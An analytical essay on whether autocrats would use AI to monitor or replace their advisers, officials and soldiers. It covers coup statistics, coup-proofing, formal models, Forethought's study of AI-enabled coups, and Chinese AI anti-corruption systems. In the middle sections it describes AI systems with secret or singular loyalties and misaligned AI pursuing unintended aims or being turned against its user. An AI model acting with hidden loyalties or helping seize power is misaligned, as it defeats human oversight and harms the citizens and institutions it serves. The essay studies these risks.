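# Would autocrats replace their advisers and officials with AI?

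## Why do autocrats fear the people who serve them?

An autocrat is a ruler whom citizens cannot remove through free and fair elections. He can still be forced out, usually by someone who worked for him, so many autocrats prefer loyal mediocrities to capable officials. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do an official's work seem to remove the need to choose between loyalty and competence. The question is whether autocrats would replace their advisers and officials with AI, and whether doing so would make them safer. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) describes how rulers might hope to use AI to watch their subordinates more closely and to run the state with fewer of them.

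In some autocracies, a party, an army or a royal family controls appointments and can restrain or replace the leader. In a personalist regime, one person controls appointments, policy and the security services. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), argues that personalist regimes grow out of the other kinds. A leader takes office as first among equals and encroaches on his allies' share of power. If they repeatedly fail to stop him, he becomes too strong for them to threaten. Stalin followed this path inside a party, but Svolik thinks this is rare, because allies who can still rebel have strong reason to do so early.

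### How autocrats lose power

Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least one day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by non-constitutional means, which excludes natural deaths, elections, hereditary successions and votes by a ruling body. He could establish unambiguously how 303 of them lost power.

| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup d'état | 205 | 68% |
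| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepping down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik uses "coup" to mean the forced removal of a leader by any regime insider, soldier or not, so Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 counts alongside the army officers' overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana two years later. This broad definition is useful for a question about advisers and civil officials, although the total does not show how many of the 205 leaders civilians removed. The 68% is a share of forced exits, not of all autocrats. Coups are still the most common form of forced exit when Svolik excludes leaders who lasted less than a year.

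He traces the violence of these exits to two features of autocratic politics. No court or other independent authority can make the ruler and his allies keep their agreements, and they all know that force may settle a dispute in the end. An ally who suspects that the ruler is about to strip him of power has nobody to appeal to, and can deter the ruler only by threatening to remove him first.

Insiders don't threaten all autocrats equally, though. Rulers who have already broken their allies, whom Svolik calls established autocrats, tend to leave office for other reasons: a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. This is partly circular, since observers recognise an invincible autocrat partly by the fact that nobody has removed him. Still, it suggests that rulers who share power with insiders have the most to fear from them.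 Such a ruler may not dare to remove these insiders while they are able to stage a coup. Jun Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators tend to eliminate rivals when the rivals' capacity for a coup is temporarily low, for instance just after a successful coup has put the dictator in power.

### A servant who can become the master

Autocrats accept this danger because they cannot govern alone. When Bashar al-Asad became president of Syria in 2000, he depended on a coalition that his father had assembled from old comrades-in-arms, business elites and officials of the ruling Baath Party. Economists call this a principal-agent relationship. The principal wants something done, and the agent who does it has his own aims and usually knows more about the job. Scott Gehlbach, a political scientist who is modelling the relationship between dictators and their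 right-hand men, points out that the autocratic version is peculiar because the agent can try to become the principal.

The ruler delegates several tasks, and each gives the person who performs it some means of acting against him. He needs people to inform him, and they can hide or distort what they know. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Putkaradze, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a dictator who relies solely on his advisers' reports. He also needs advice, and an adviser learns the ruler's plans and weak points, which a rival would pay to know. The administrators who run his ministries and provinces spend money and fill posts, and an ambitious one can use those powers to build his own following, though probably far more of them will shirk or steal.

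Coercion is the most dangerous task to delegate, and soldiers can end a ruler's career without seizing power. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his forces to disperse protesters in Bucharest. As the protests spread, the army refused to keep using force, and within days a military tribunal tried him and soldiers shot him. Svolik uses the case as an example of a popular uprising, so the 68% for coups understates how often a ruler's fate depends on the people who serve him. Jack Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* centers on this second form of disloyalty, in which the army stands aside while someone else overthrows the ruler instead of staging a coup itself.

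### Coup-proofing

Political scientists use the term coup-proofing for the measures rulers take to keep insiders from seizing power. The standard account, James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999), studies Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria and applies the term only to defences against military coups. Quinlivan begins with how routine coups had once been in the region. Plotters in Arab states attempted 55 between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. By his count, Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, though other scholars count fewer. Hafez al-Asad took power in the last of them and held it for three decades.

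Quinlivan finds five elements in the three regimes:

- They give the posts that matter most in a coup to people bound to the ruler by family, tribe or religion.
- They maintain a second armed force parallel to the regular army.
- They run several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watch the army and one another and report to the leadership by separate channels.
- They encourage technical expertise in the regular army.
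- They pay for all of this.

The fourth element sits awkwardly with the idea that autocrats simply want stupid generals.

The first is limited because the groups on which a ruler can rely, which Quinlivan calls "communities of trust", are small. The Saudi royal family made up about 0.2% of the country's population, Saddam Hussein's tribe about 0.1% of Iraq's, and the Alawites, the religious minority to which the Asads belong, about 12% of Syria's. For every 1,000 Syrians there were 120 Alawites, of whom about 14 were men aged 20 to 39. Even if all of these men had joined the security services, the force would have fallen short of the 20 per 1,000 that Quinlivan thinks a state may need to hold down a population in open conflict. A large field army is even harder to staff this way. To fill one division with 10,000 men of that age, a community needs more than 70,000 members and has to send every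 eligible man. So a ruler can find enough people he trusts for the palace guard and the secret police, but he has to rely on people he doesn't trust to staff the rest of the state.

Counterbalancing means setting armed or intelligence bodies against one another so that none can act alone, as in Quinlivan's second and third elements. Erica De Bruin (2018) tested its effects in *Preventing Coups d'état*, using data on security forces in many countries and sixteen case studies. Coup attempts against rulers who counterbalance are less likely to succeed, mainly because members of the rival forces have an incentive to resist the plotters. The difficulty of coordinating a plot across several forces matters less. However, counterbalancing is not associated with fewer attempts, according to a summary of the article from Hamilton College, where De Bruin teaches. In a later interview with the college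 about her book on the subject, she added that counterbalancing can provoke new attempts and damage an army's effectiveness.

Holger Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, also finds mixed results. Coups there became less frequent, and sophisticated coup-proofing kept rulers in office longer, but their risk of falling to a coup while in office stayed high. Coup-proofing seems to help a ruler survive disloyal subordinates without making them loyal.

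### The loyalty-competence trade-off

Another defence is to choose subordinates who are less able to betray the ruler. This involves a loyalty-competence trade-off, because able people could betray him and weak ones serve him badly. "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, gave the first formal model of this trade-off, using "vizier" for any close subordinate. In a 2013 Moscow Times article for general readers, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the two called it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is poor for precise forecasts.

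In this model, the ruler first picks a vizier, knowing how competent he is. An enemy then threatens the ruler, and the vizier decides whether to defend his master or betray him. The vizier may know how strong the enemy is, but the ruler does not. Competence here means skill at judging whether a plot is serious or hopeless. That skill makes the vizier valuable, but it also lets him pick the right moment to change sides.

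Suppose, using invented numbers, that staying loyal is worth 4 to a vizier, joining a successful plot is worth 6, and joining a failed one means death, worth 0. He does better by joining only when the plot's chance of success is above two-thirds. Suppose also that half of all plots are strong enough to succeed with his help. A vizier who cannot tell strong plots from weak ones gives each one an even chance, so he stays loyal. One who can tell them apart joins the strong ones. The ruler could keep this abler vizier loyal by making his post worth more than 6, whereas the less able one stays loyal for 4.

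The same numbers show why weaker rulers pick worse viziers. Suppose only one plot in ten could succeed against a secure ruler, and his vizier judges plots correctly nine times in ten. Out of 100 plots, the vizier would judge 18 to be strong, made up of nine of the ten strong plots and nine of the 90 weak ones. His odds of being right about a plot he judges strong are therefore only even, so he stays loyal. Under an insecure ruler, against whom half of all plots could succeed, he would be right about 90% of the plots he judged strong, and he would join. That ruler is safe only with a vizier who judges plots correctly less than two-thirds of the time. Egorov and Sonin add that a ruler's rewards and punishments depend on his own survival, so an insecure ruler's promises and threats carry less weight.

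No ruler in the model wants a complete fool, since a vizier who cannot recognise a weak enemy wastes resources fighting it. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin connect the choice of subordinates to repression. Repression reduces the threat to the ruler but makes losing power worse for him, so he values loyalty more and competence less. His decisions get worse, and better-informed subordinates have no chance to stop the worst of them. They have in mind disasters on the scale of Mao's Great Leap Forward.

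### The guardianship dilemma

The military form of the problem is older, and scholars call it the guardianship dilemma. An army strong enough to protect the ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) disputes the usual inference that greater outside threats make a coup more likely by forcing the ruler to arm his generals. It argues that a general who seizes power also inherits the enemy, and that if the enemy is dangerous enough, power is not worth seizing.

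In their model the ruler chooses a general of competence θ and gives him military resources m. The general's fighting strength is the product θm. The ruler's own guard has strength 1, the outside threat has strength T, and each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the combined strength. The general enjoys a benefit b under the present regime, would enjoy 1 as ruler, and pays a cost c for attempting a coup. If he is defeated at any point he gets nothing. His two options are then worth:

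- loyalty: b × θm/(θm + T)
- a coup: θm/(θm + 1) × θm/(θm + T) − c

A larger T shrinks the prize in both lines but leaves the cost of the coup unchanged, so loyalty becomes the better choice once T exceeds (θm/c) × [θm/(θm + 1) − (b + c)]. McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with b = 0.25, c = 0.30 and θ = 16. With those values, a general who is given a quarter of a unit of resources has a strength of 4. He rebels against a threat of 1, because a coup is worth 0.34 to him and loyalty only 0.20. If the threat is 4, a coup is worth 0.10 and loyalty 0.125, so he stays loyal.

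A ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore always prevent a coup. Against the small threat in this example, he gives the general about a quarter fewer resources than the country's defence requires. The risk of a coup returns when only the general knows how serious the threat is, which is common because assessing threats is part of a general's job. If the ruler expects a large threat, he arms the general for it and faces a coup if the threat turns out to be small. If he wrongly expects a small one, his army stays loyal but is too weak to win. In this account, coups result much more from the ruler's ignorance than from the size of the foreign threat.

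McMahon and Slantchev also reject the idea that rulers should choose incompetent officers. They object in particular that competence in Egorov and Sonin's model has nothing to do with the ability to defeat an enemy. They argue that a ruler should hire the ablest general available, preferably from a group that already profits from the regime, and keep him short of arms, because resources are expensive for the ruler and competence is free.

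The objection is a good one for generals but weaker for advisers, whose competence is largely judgement. A ruler can withhold tanks from an army, but an adviser who knows too little to be dangerous is not much use. The older model therefore seems the better guide for advisers, who are at the centre of the AI question.

The evidence on outside threats is only suggestive. McMahon and Slantchev cite work that found coups to be less likely during wars and international crises, as their model would predict, but that work offers other explanations, such as that an army at war has fewer opportunities to plot. Paine argues that the loyalty effect is limited, because competent armies often survive a change of regime intact and so have little reason to fight for a particular ruler. In his account, a competent army will be loyal only when a radical movement threatens everyone in the elite, and rulers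 put competence first only in that case.

Iraq under Saddam Hussein shows both the drawbacks of coup-proofing and why rulers do it anyway. Saddam filled his security apparatus largely with Sunni Arabs, who made up about a fifth of the population. McMahon and Slantchev argue that he could loosen his controls on the army during the war with Iran in the 1980s mainly because it was fighting for the survival of the state. Even so, Quinlivan describes the army as unable to reach its potential while the leadership kept diverting resources to its own protection. In 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove the army out of Kuwait. The coalition was so much better armed that nobody can say how much coup-proofing contributed to the defeat. Many observers expected Saddam's officers to overthrow him afterwards, but he stayed in power until American troops removed him in 2003.

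## Why might an AI system look safer than a capable official?

An AI system seems to offer a ruler an able official's skills without the official's own interests. The argument that a frightened autocrat should want AI for this reason runs as follows:

1. Able subordinates threaten a ruler more than weak ones do, so a ruler who fears his own people puts up with weak ones.
2. AI systems can do part of these people's work, and do it better than a weak official.
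3. An AI system has no ambition, family, faction or following, so it has no motive to betray him.
4. A fearful ruler therefore gains more from AI than a secure ruler, who can already afford to employ able people.

The models of the loyalty-competence trade-off support the first premise for advisers, though McMahon and Slantchev dispute it for generals. Later sections test the second premise separately for advice and for armed force, because AI could be good at one and useless at the other. They give the most space to the third premise, which has an obvious gap. A system with no ambition can still serve an ambitious engineer, vendor or foreign government, and it may also acquire aims that nobody intended. The conclusion also implies that the rulers with the most to fear from their subordinates should be the keenest to automate, and a later section compares this prediction with what governments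 have done.

### Monitoring and substitution

Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier apply this reasoning to present-day dictatorships in *The AI Autocrat* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay. They argue that AI could offer autocrats two ways out of the trade-off. Gunitsky calls these monitoring and substitution in his academic work.

A ruler can keep a human official and use AI to monitor him. Gunitsky's example is a system that flags a change in a local official's spending or meeting schedule. Rulers have long used informants for this, but informants have interests of their own and may well be friends with the official they report on. If AI helps a ruler catch treachery earlier, he can risk employing more capable officials.

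Under substitution, AI replaces the official and does the work. The essay opens with an example from Russian television. Two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Channel One, burst onto the set of the evening news with a handwritten sign telling viewers not to believe propaganda. In October 2024 Margarita Simonyan, who runs the state network RT, told an interviewer that a growing number of its presenters were not real people. She was pleased that they needed no salary or insurance, and that the police would not arrest them or search their homes.

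The case illustrates the idea but is weaker evidence of the motive. Simonyan spoke of money and trouble with the police, and Gunitsky added the point that artificial presenters will not wave anti-war signs. Ovsyannikova worked behind the scenes, so a channel that replaced only its presenters would still have employed her, although it might have had no live set for her to run onto. Gunitsky and Schneier themselves attribute the absence of later protests partly to tighter security and fear.

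### Singular loyalty

Even a machine without ambition will obey the ruler only if somebody designs it to. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine such designs in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from Forethought, a research institute that works on the strategic consequences of AI. They call AI systems singularly loyal when they serve one person or a small group. This loyalty is open, in that everyone may know that the systems put the leader's orders above the law and the institution in which they work, whereas a system with a secret loyalty only appears to serve its official master.

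Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, all of whom can withhold their effort. The study starts from that dependence. It is mostly about how somebody might seize power, including in a democracy, but the same dependence applies to a sitting autocrat trying to keep it. Forethought regards people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial historical check on power.

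Davidson describes a subtler limit in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025. A leader gathering power has to give his supporters an ideology and plausible reasons for each step, which makes it hard to grab power too brazenly. Even after a successful coup, the new rulers need the rest of the country to go along with them. Davidson mentions soldiers in Ghana who seized power but handed it back to a more democratic government because dissatisfaction was so widespread. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI would weaken this limit, because a ruler could use it to replace people who refused to cooperate.

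Forethought points out that the leader of a successful coup could also use AI to replace everyone who helped him, including his closest allies. This may be the greatest attraction for an autocrat who came to power as first among equals, since he would no longer have to share power with them.

Forethought expects pressure for AI systems to follow the law, established rules and ethical norms, especially in governments and armies, where scrutiny is greatest, so it does not expect them to be loyal to leaders by default. A leader might overcome this pressure because he has the authority and the incentive to insist on loyalty. Correct behaviour is also hard to specify, because two authorities may disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis, and the designers have to decide whose orders count. In a war or other emergency, few people will have time to check. In one of Forethought's invented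 scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put his directives first, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let him go ahead.

An autocrat in a personalist regime has already removed most of the obstacles in that story. He needs no friendly judge and has little to fear from the press. But he faces the same technical obstacle as the president. Forethought is writing about AI that surpasses top human experts and is much more capable than the systems of April 2025, and somebody still has to build the ruler's preferences into it and check that they are there.

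### What betrayal looks like

The ruler depends on his subordinates for information, advice, administration and coercion, and AI would remove a different danger in each.

An intelligence chief who learns of a plot can betray his ruler by keeping it to himself until he sees who is winning. More often, officials hide their own failures, such as a bad harvest or an unfinished road. Gunitsky notes that Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening when Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company, sent his men towards Moscow in 2023. An AI system that sorted intercepted calls, camera footage and regional reports for the ruler would replace an intermediary who has a career to protect, but it would still depend on the governors who write the regional reports.

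The system would also make mistakes. Jason Lian observes in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that anyone who uses software to predict disloyalty has to choose a threshold for labeling a person as risky. A low threshold catches more real challengers but also flags innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses genuine threats.

An adviser can sell the ruler's plans, join a promising plot or recommend whatever suits his own faction. A rival cannot tempt an AI system by promising it a ministry, and the AI might also give the ruler better advice than any courtier. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns that a country, group or individual could use AI as a "virtual Bismarck" for geopolitical strategy. He imagines a data centre full of AI systems as capable as geniuses, which could work out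 how best to use autonomous weapons, surveillance and propaganda to seize power, and could probably find methods he has not thought of.

Amodei worries about how effective such an adviser would be, and doesn't discuss whether rulers fear their human advisers. But the name "virtual Bismarck" is relevant here, because Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian minister who unified Germany, often got his way with his king by threatening to resign. An AI adviser couldn't make that threat, though a company that could switch it off would have similar power over the ruler.

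In the AXRP interview, Davidson was less sure that this skill would come soon. He reasoned that a model can learn persuasion from the many conversations in its training data that show what persuaded people, but gets far less practice at choosing political plans and observing their results, which depend on a whole society. He expected strategic planning to arrive somewhat later than skill at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. If he is right, a ruler could automate much of his palace's paperwork before he could replace the adviser who knows his plans.

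If AI did administrative work such as allocating licences or school funds, officials would lose the chance to steal, appoint relatives or build a following by doing favours. Replacing officials would also remove a source of quiet resistance. Davidson points out that the humans who carry out a policy have some ethical standards, and that many joined the government because they believed in a broad programme. AI systems could follow a leader's instructions with far fewer objections.

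Better surveillance does little to stop soldiers and police from turning on the ruler or refusing to fire on a crowd. As Lian (2026) writes in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, "seeing is not enforcing", and the people who enforce can shirk, defect or disobey. Amodei similarly writes that autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they need humans to carry out orders, and humans are often unwilling to go beyond a certain level of cruelty. Only machines that can use force without human operators would remove that limit. In January 2026, Amodei described the drones in the Russia-Ukraine war as not yet fully autonomous.

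A ruler could benefit without automating a whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and a small automated guard might be enough to defeat such a coup. The guard would also avoid the shortage of trusted men that Quinlivan found in Syria and Iraq, because a ruler can order more machines but has a limited number of relatives.

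### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how loyal an AI system would have to be. Suppose an outside threat to the ruler arises with probability 0.20 each year, and he can choose one of three candidates to defeat it. He loses office if the threat succeeds or if the candidate betrays him. Let h be the yearly probability that the AI brings him down, either because somebody else gains control of it or because it pursues aims of its own.

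| Who does the job | Share of threats defeated | Yearly chance of successful betrayal | Yearly chance that the ruler loses office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable official | 90% | 10% | 11.8% |
| Mediocre official | 50% | 1% | 10.9% |
| AI system | 80% | h | 4% + 0.96h |

To survive the year, the ruler has to escape both dangers. If they are independent, his chance of survival is the chance of escaping the outside threat multiplied by the chance of escaping betrayal:

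- Capable official: (1 − 0.20 × 0.10) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882
- Mediocre official: (1 − 0.20 × 0.50) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891
- AI system: (1 − 0.20 × 0.20) × (1 − h) = 0.96 × (1 − h)

Of the two humans, the ruler picks the mediocre official, although the capable one is far better at defeating threats. The AI is safer than the mediocre official if 0.96 × (1 − h) is greater than 0.891, so h must be below about 7.2%. If h is 2%, the ruler's yearly risk falls from 10.9% with the mediocre official to 5.9% with the AI. If the numbers stay the same for ten years, his chance of lasting that long rises from 32% to 54%.

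People who disagree about whether AI would make autocrats safer therefore disagree mostly about h, which nobody has a good way to measure. Svolik could count hundreds of rulers who lost office by force, but there is no comparable record of rulers who entrusted their safety to AI. Officials also tend to betray a ruler one at a time, whereas a ruler who runs ten ministries on copies of the same model might lose control of all ten at once.

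The ruler must act on his own estimate of h, which may be wrong. If he believes it is 2% when it is really 12%, he will adopt the AI and raise his yearly risk to 15.5%, which is higher than with either official. Davidson makes this point about misalignment, which is when a system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A leader would be unwise to put an AI system in charge of his army if he knew it was misaligned, but he might well do so if he wrongly thought it was loyal.

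The example also supports the claim that fearful rulers gain most. Suppose a more secure ruler faces the same outside threat, but his capable official has only a 2% chance a year of successfully betraying him. With that official, his yearly risk is 3.96%. An AI that nobody could turn against him would raise it to 4%, so he has no reason to switch. The fearful ruler would cut his risk by more than half with the same AI.

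This comparison assumes that h is the same for both rulers, but it may differ. Rivals who can tempt a weak ruler's ministers can also tempt the people who run his computers, and his promises and threats carry less weight with those people too. If h rises with a ruler's insecurity, the rulers who most want AI may also be the least able to trust it.

Good monitoring also makes replacing officials with AI less attractive, even though both serve the same purpose. If surveillance halves the capable official's chance of successful betrayal from 10% to 5%, the ruler's risk with him in office falls to 6.9%, and the ruler no longer needs the mediocre official. An AI replacement would then be worth having only if it kept h below about 3.0%.

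### Followers, local knowledge and blame

The example leaves out much of what an official brings besides his work. Some officials hold their posts because they bring followers, regardless of their skill as administrators. A minister from a powerful tribe gives its members a reason to support the regime, and if the ruler replaces him with software, they may look for another ruler.

Suppose removing the official raises the yearly probability of an outside threat from 20% to 30%, because his followers join the opposition. The AI is then better than the mediocrity only if h is below about 5.2%. If the probability of a threat rises to 50%, the limit on h falls to 1%, and the AI must be as trustworthy as the mediocrity.

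Officials also know things that nobody has written down. A district chief may know which family controls the water supply and which village headman lies about his harvest. An AI system could learn some of this from phone records and payments, but people who expect the state to use it against them will try to keep it out of the records. The ruler would still need somebody in the district, who could deceive him.

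A human official can take the blame. A ruler can sack his agriculture minister after a famine and claim that the man misled him. It is harder to blame a machine that he chose himself and praised as loyal to him alone. He might blame the vendor or the engineers, but that would mean admitting that other people helped run his government.

This objection doesn't apply equally to every post. A translator, a budget analyst or a speechwriter brings no followers into the ruler's coalition, and few people outside the palace would notice his dismissal. The ruler could replace such people at fairly little risk, but most of them were never likely to overthrow him. Governors, generals and party bosses are more dangerous largely because they have followers, which is also why he can't easily replace them. So the argument that a ruler would replace officials out of fear is weakest for the officials he fears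 most, unless AI becomes able to supply the force and cooperation they now bring.

The ruler could soften this problem by keeping the loyal mediocrity as minister, who has followers and can serve as a scapegoat, and letting AI do the thinking. If the pair defeats 80% of threats and the minister's chance of successful betrayal stays at 1%, the arrangement beats the mediocrity alone as long as h is below 6.25%. This limit is only slightly stricter than the one for the AI alone, and the ruler avoids driving the minister's followers into opposition.

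But the minister may not stay harmless once he has a good AI adviser. Egorov and Sonin argue that a weak vizier is loyal because he cannot tell a promising plot from a hopeless one. The AI could tell him, unless the ruler made it report to the palace and show the minister only what he needed for his work.

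## Can AI watch officials instead of replacing them?

A ruler who keeps his officials and uses AI to watch them also keeps their followers, their local knowledge and somebody to blame. Monitoring officials is much easier than replacing them, because the AI only has to compare records, not run a ministry. China has years of experience with this kind of monitoring.

Monitoring also makes the ruler less dependent on informants. If an official's brother-in-law buys three flats, the land registry has a record of it no matter who the official's friends are. But somebody still has to decide which records to collect and which entries look suspicious. The translator David Cowhig (2026) writes in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption* that how the Chinese systems work in practice depends on who controls the data and who defines an anomaly.

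### Zero Trust

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's discipline bodies built the best-known of these systems, Zero Trust. Stephen Chen first reported on it in the 2019 South China Morning Post article *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*.

Zero Trust had access to more than 150 protected databases in central and local government. It used them to map each official's social relationships, and then looked for changes such as a jump in bank savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of the official, a relative or a friend. It calculated the probability that each change was corrupt and alerted the authorities if the result passed a set threshold. It could also retrieve satellite images to help investigators check whether the money for a village road had ended up in an official's pocket. Discipline officials had spent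 many hours labelling unusual entries by hand to train it, so it looked for what they already considered suspicious.

By Chen's count, Zero Trust had caught 8,721 government employees engaging in embezzlement, abuse of power, misuse of public funds or nepotism since 2012. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. The system was bad at explaining how it reached its results, so people had to confirm each one. Zhang Yi, a discipline official in Ningxiang in Hunan province, said his agency used the results only as a reference and humans always made the final decision.

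The system ran in 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area. These places were fairly poor and remote, and one researcher said they were chosen to avoid large-scale resistance among bureaucrats, especially the most powerful. So the trial did not cover the officials who could most plausibly threaten the leadership.

The system still met resistance. By the time Chen wrote, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan, had switched it off. One researcher suggested that officials there "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". Zhang said his agency was under enormous pressure. In Xiushui county in Jiangxi, where the system was still running, some officials objected that no law or regulation authorised a computer to search sensitive databases. The researchers had little or no hope of a national rollout.

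Gunitsky dates the start of the rollback to 2019 and thinks the system was probably too effective for the liking of the bureaucrats it monitored. Wang and Li (2026), in *数智赋能纪检监察监督的现实困境与优化路径*, a Chinese journal article on the obstacles to digital supervision, state as fact that the system's efficiency led to its closure. In Chen's headline, this was only a question, and he relied largely on unnamed people who had worked on the project. None of the local authorities replied to him.

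The number of cases doesn't establish how well Zero Trust worked either. Chen also reports that the party had disciplined an estimated 1.4 million people nationwide since 2012. One per cent of that is 14,000, so 8,721 cases in 1% of the country is not remarkable. The comparison is rough, because poor counties probably have fewer officials than average and ordinary investigators must have caught others there. Officials clearly disliked Zero Trust, but that doesn't show it worked well, because they would have disliked a mediocre system too.

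### What runs in China now

The party is still pursuing the idea. In January 2026 its discipline commission called for faster work on a digital supervision system and stressed that officials must use the technology lawfully, as Yang (2026) reports in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*. The next month, eight government agencies published guidelines on using AI to look for bid-rigging in public tenders, according to Reuters' *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*.

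China still has no single national system. Provinces and cities build their own, as the Chinese commentator Ma Jiangbo (2026) explains in *用AI查贪官*, an article on catching corrupt officials with AI. Zhejiang province launched one in 2021 that now connects 153 government systems and runs more than 2,900 models. By August 2025 it had produced 198,000 red alerts, its most serious kind. Investigators had confirmed 73% of them and recovered 1.4 billion yuan, but had turned only 59,000 alerts, about 30%, into leads on possible misconduct. A confirmed alert therefore often means an irregularity rather than a crime.

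Much of this work is simple cross-checking. In Ningbo, a city in Zhejiang, an alert exposed a village official who drew a government subsidy for his post while claiming more than 50,000 yuan in unemployment benefits. Each payment looked proper to the office that made it. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Stefanie Kam, RSIS, 2025) describes a similar case in the northern city of Suihua, where investigators used the DeepSeek language model to find that three dead people were still receiving old-age subsidies.

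Humans still confirm the findings. In one Zhejiang case, the software flagged a street-lighting tender in which the winner had scored suspiciously high against 25 rivals. Investigators followed the lead to Feng Jiang, an official who had taken bribes to fix the result, and a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Ma adds that the authorities avoid the phrase "AI anti-corruption" because it would suggest that a machine decides who is guilty, when the law requires a person to answer for the decision. Wang and Li warn that language models can cite the wrong law or invent cases.

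All these figures are about graft, but *科技赋能政治监督* (2026), in the discipline commission's newspaper, describes something closer to political monitoring. One city pools data from 27 agencies to rate the "political ecology" of the party committees under it, and issues warnings graded by risk. But a ruler could not learn from a score for a whole committee which of its members was plotting against him.

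Monitoring officials for graft can help a leader control them even if it uncovers no plots. The Chinese Communist Party disciplined a record 983,000 people in 2025, and Hindustan Times' *Xi’s Enforcers Punished Nearly a Million in 2025* describes a campaign that has expanded beyond graft to compel loyalty to Xi Jinping. Proof of theft gives a leader a respectable reason to remove an official he distrusts on other grounds. An official who keeps his job after a warning knows that the party has a file on him, which may be enough to keep him obedient.

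### The calibration dilemma

Plots are much harder to find than theft. Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more threats but also leads to more false accusations. Lian and Jason Anastasopoulos call the choice of threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They argue that better AI will not remove it, because real threats are rare, people change their behaviour when the state watches them, and officials distort the data. They are writing about citizens, but the same trade-off applies to officials.

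Imagine a state with 10,000 officials, of whom 20 are plotting against the ruler. Its AI system flags 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else:

- True alarms: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- False alarms: 9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Only 18 of the 218 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real cases. In the table below, the top row uses invented error rates for a lower threshold, and the bottom row uses invented rates for a higher one.

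| Threshold | Plotters flagged | Plotters missed | Loyal officials flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (95% detection, 10% false alarms) | 19 | 1 | 998 | 2% |
| Medium (90% and 2%) | 18 | 2 | 200 | 8% |
| High (50% and 0.2%) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 33% |

Graft is easier to detect than plots because it is more common. If 1,000 of the same 10,000 officials were stealing, the medium threshold would produce 900 true alarms and 180 false ones, so 83% of the alarms would be right. We therefore can't use Zhejiang's 73% to predict how well a similar system would find conspirators. The province could also base its rules on more than 1,000 typical corruption cases, while no ruler has records of that many plots by his own officials.

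The problem is easier with officials than with citizens for two reasons. First, there are far fewer officials, so a security service can investigate 218 people by hand, but not the thousands of false alarms that a scan of a whole city would produce. If the investigators were as accurate as the software and made independent mistakes, they would confirm about 16 of the 18 plotters and wrongly confirm only four loyal officials. Second, a serious plot needs several people, and one arrest may expose the rest. The ruler can tolerate missing two plotters out of 20 as long as they belong to the same plot as somebody he catches.

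Both advantages can disappear, though. If all the conspirators leave their phones at home, the system may miss them all. And the security chief whose staff check the alarms may be one of the conspirators.

Mistakes about officials are also more dangerous for a ruler. A wrongly accused governor has a budget, a staff and friends in the army, so he is a greater threat than a wrongly accused shopkeeper, who may join a protest. A ruler can usually survive overlooking a dissident, but he may not survive overlooking a conspirator in his own palace. This pushes him to accuse officials on weaker evidence, even though wrongly accusing them is more dangerous.

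### How officials respond

Officials can withhold data from the system. A discipline official in Xiushui told Chen that nobody in government wanted to hand over the data Zero Trust needed, although "they usually comply with a bit of pressure". Wang and Li find the same problem years later. Agencies do not want to share their records, or share only some of them, and incompatible data formats make the gaps worse.

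Officials can also falsify what they send. Zero Trust could catch some of this by comparing records from different sources, but only if one dishonest official doesn't control all of them. Lian and Anastasopoulos add that local officials hide incidents when the leadership demands stability and exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance.

Some officials use monitoring systems for their own ends. During the pandemic, China used a colour-coded health app to control who could travel. In 2022, depositors in Henan province who had lost access to their savings wanted to travel to protest. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them. An official with similar access to an AI system that monitors loyalty could flag his rivals as disloyal or clear his friends.

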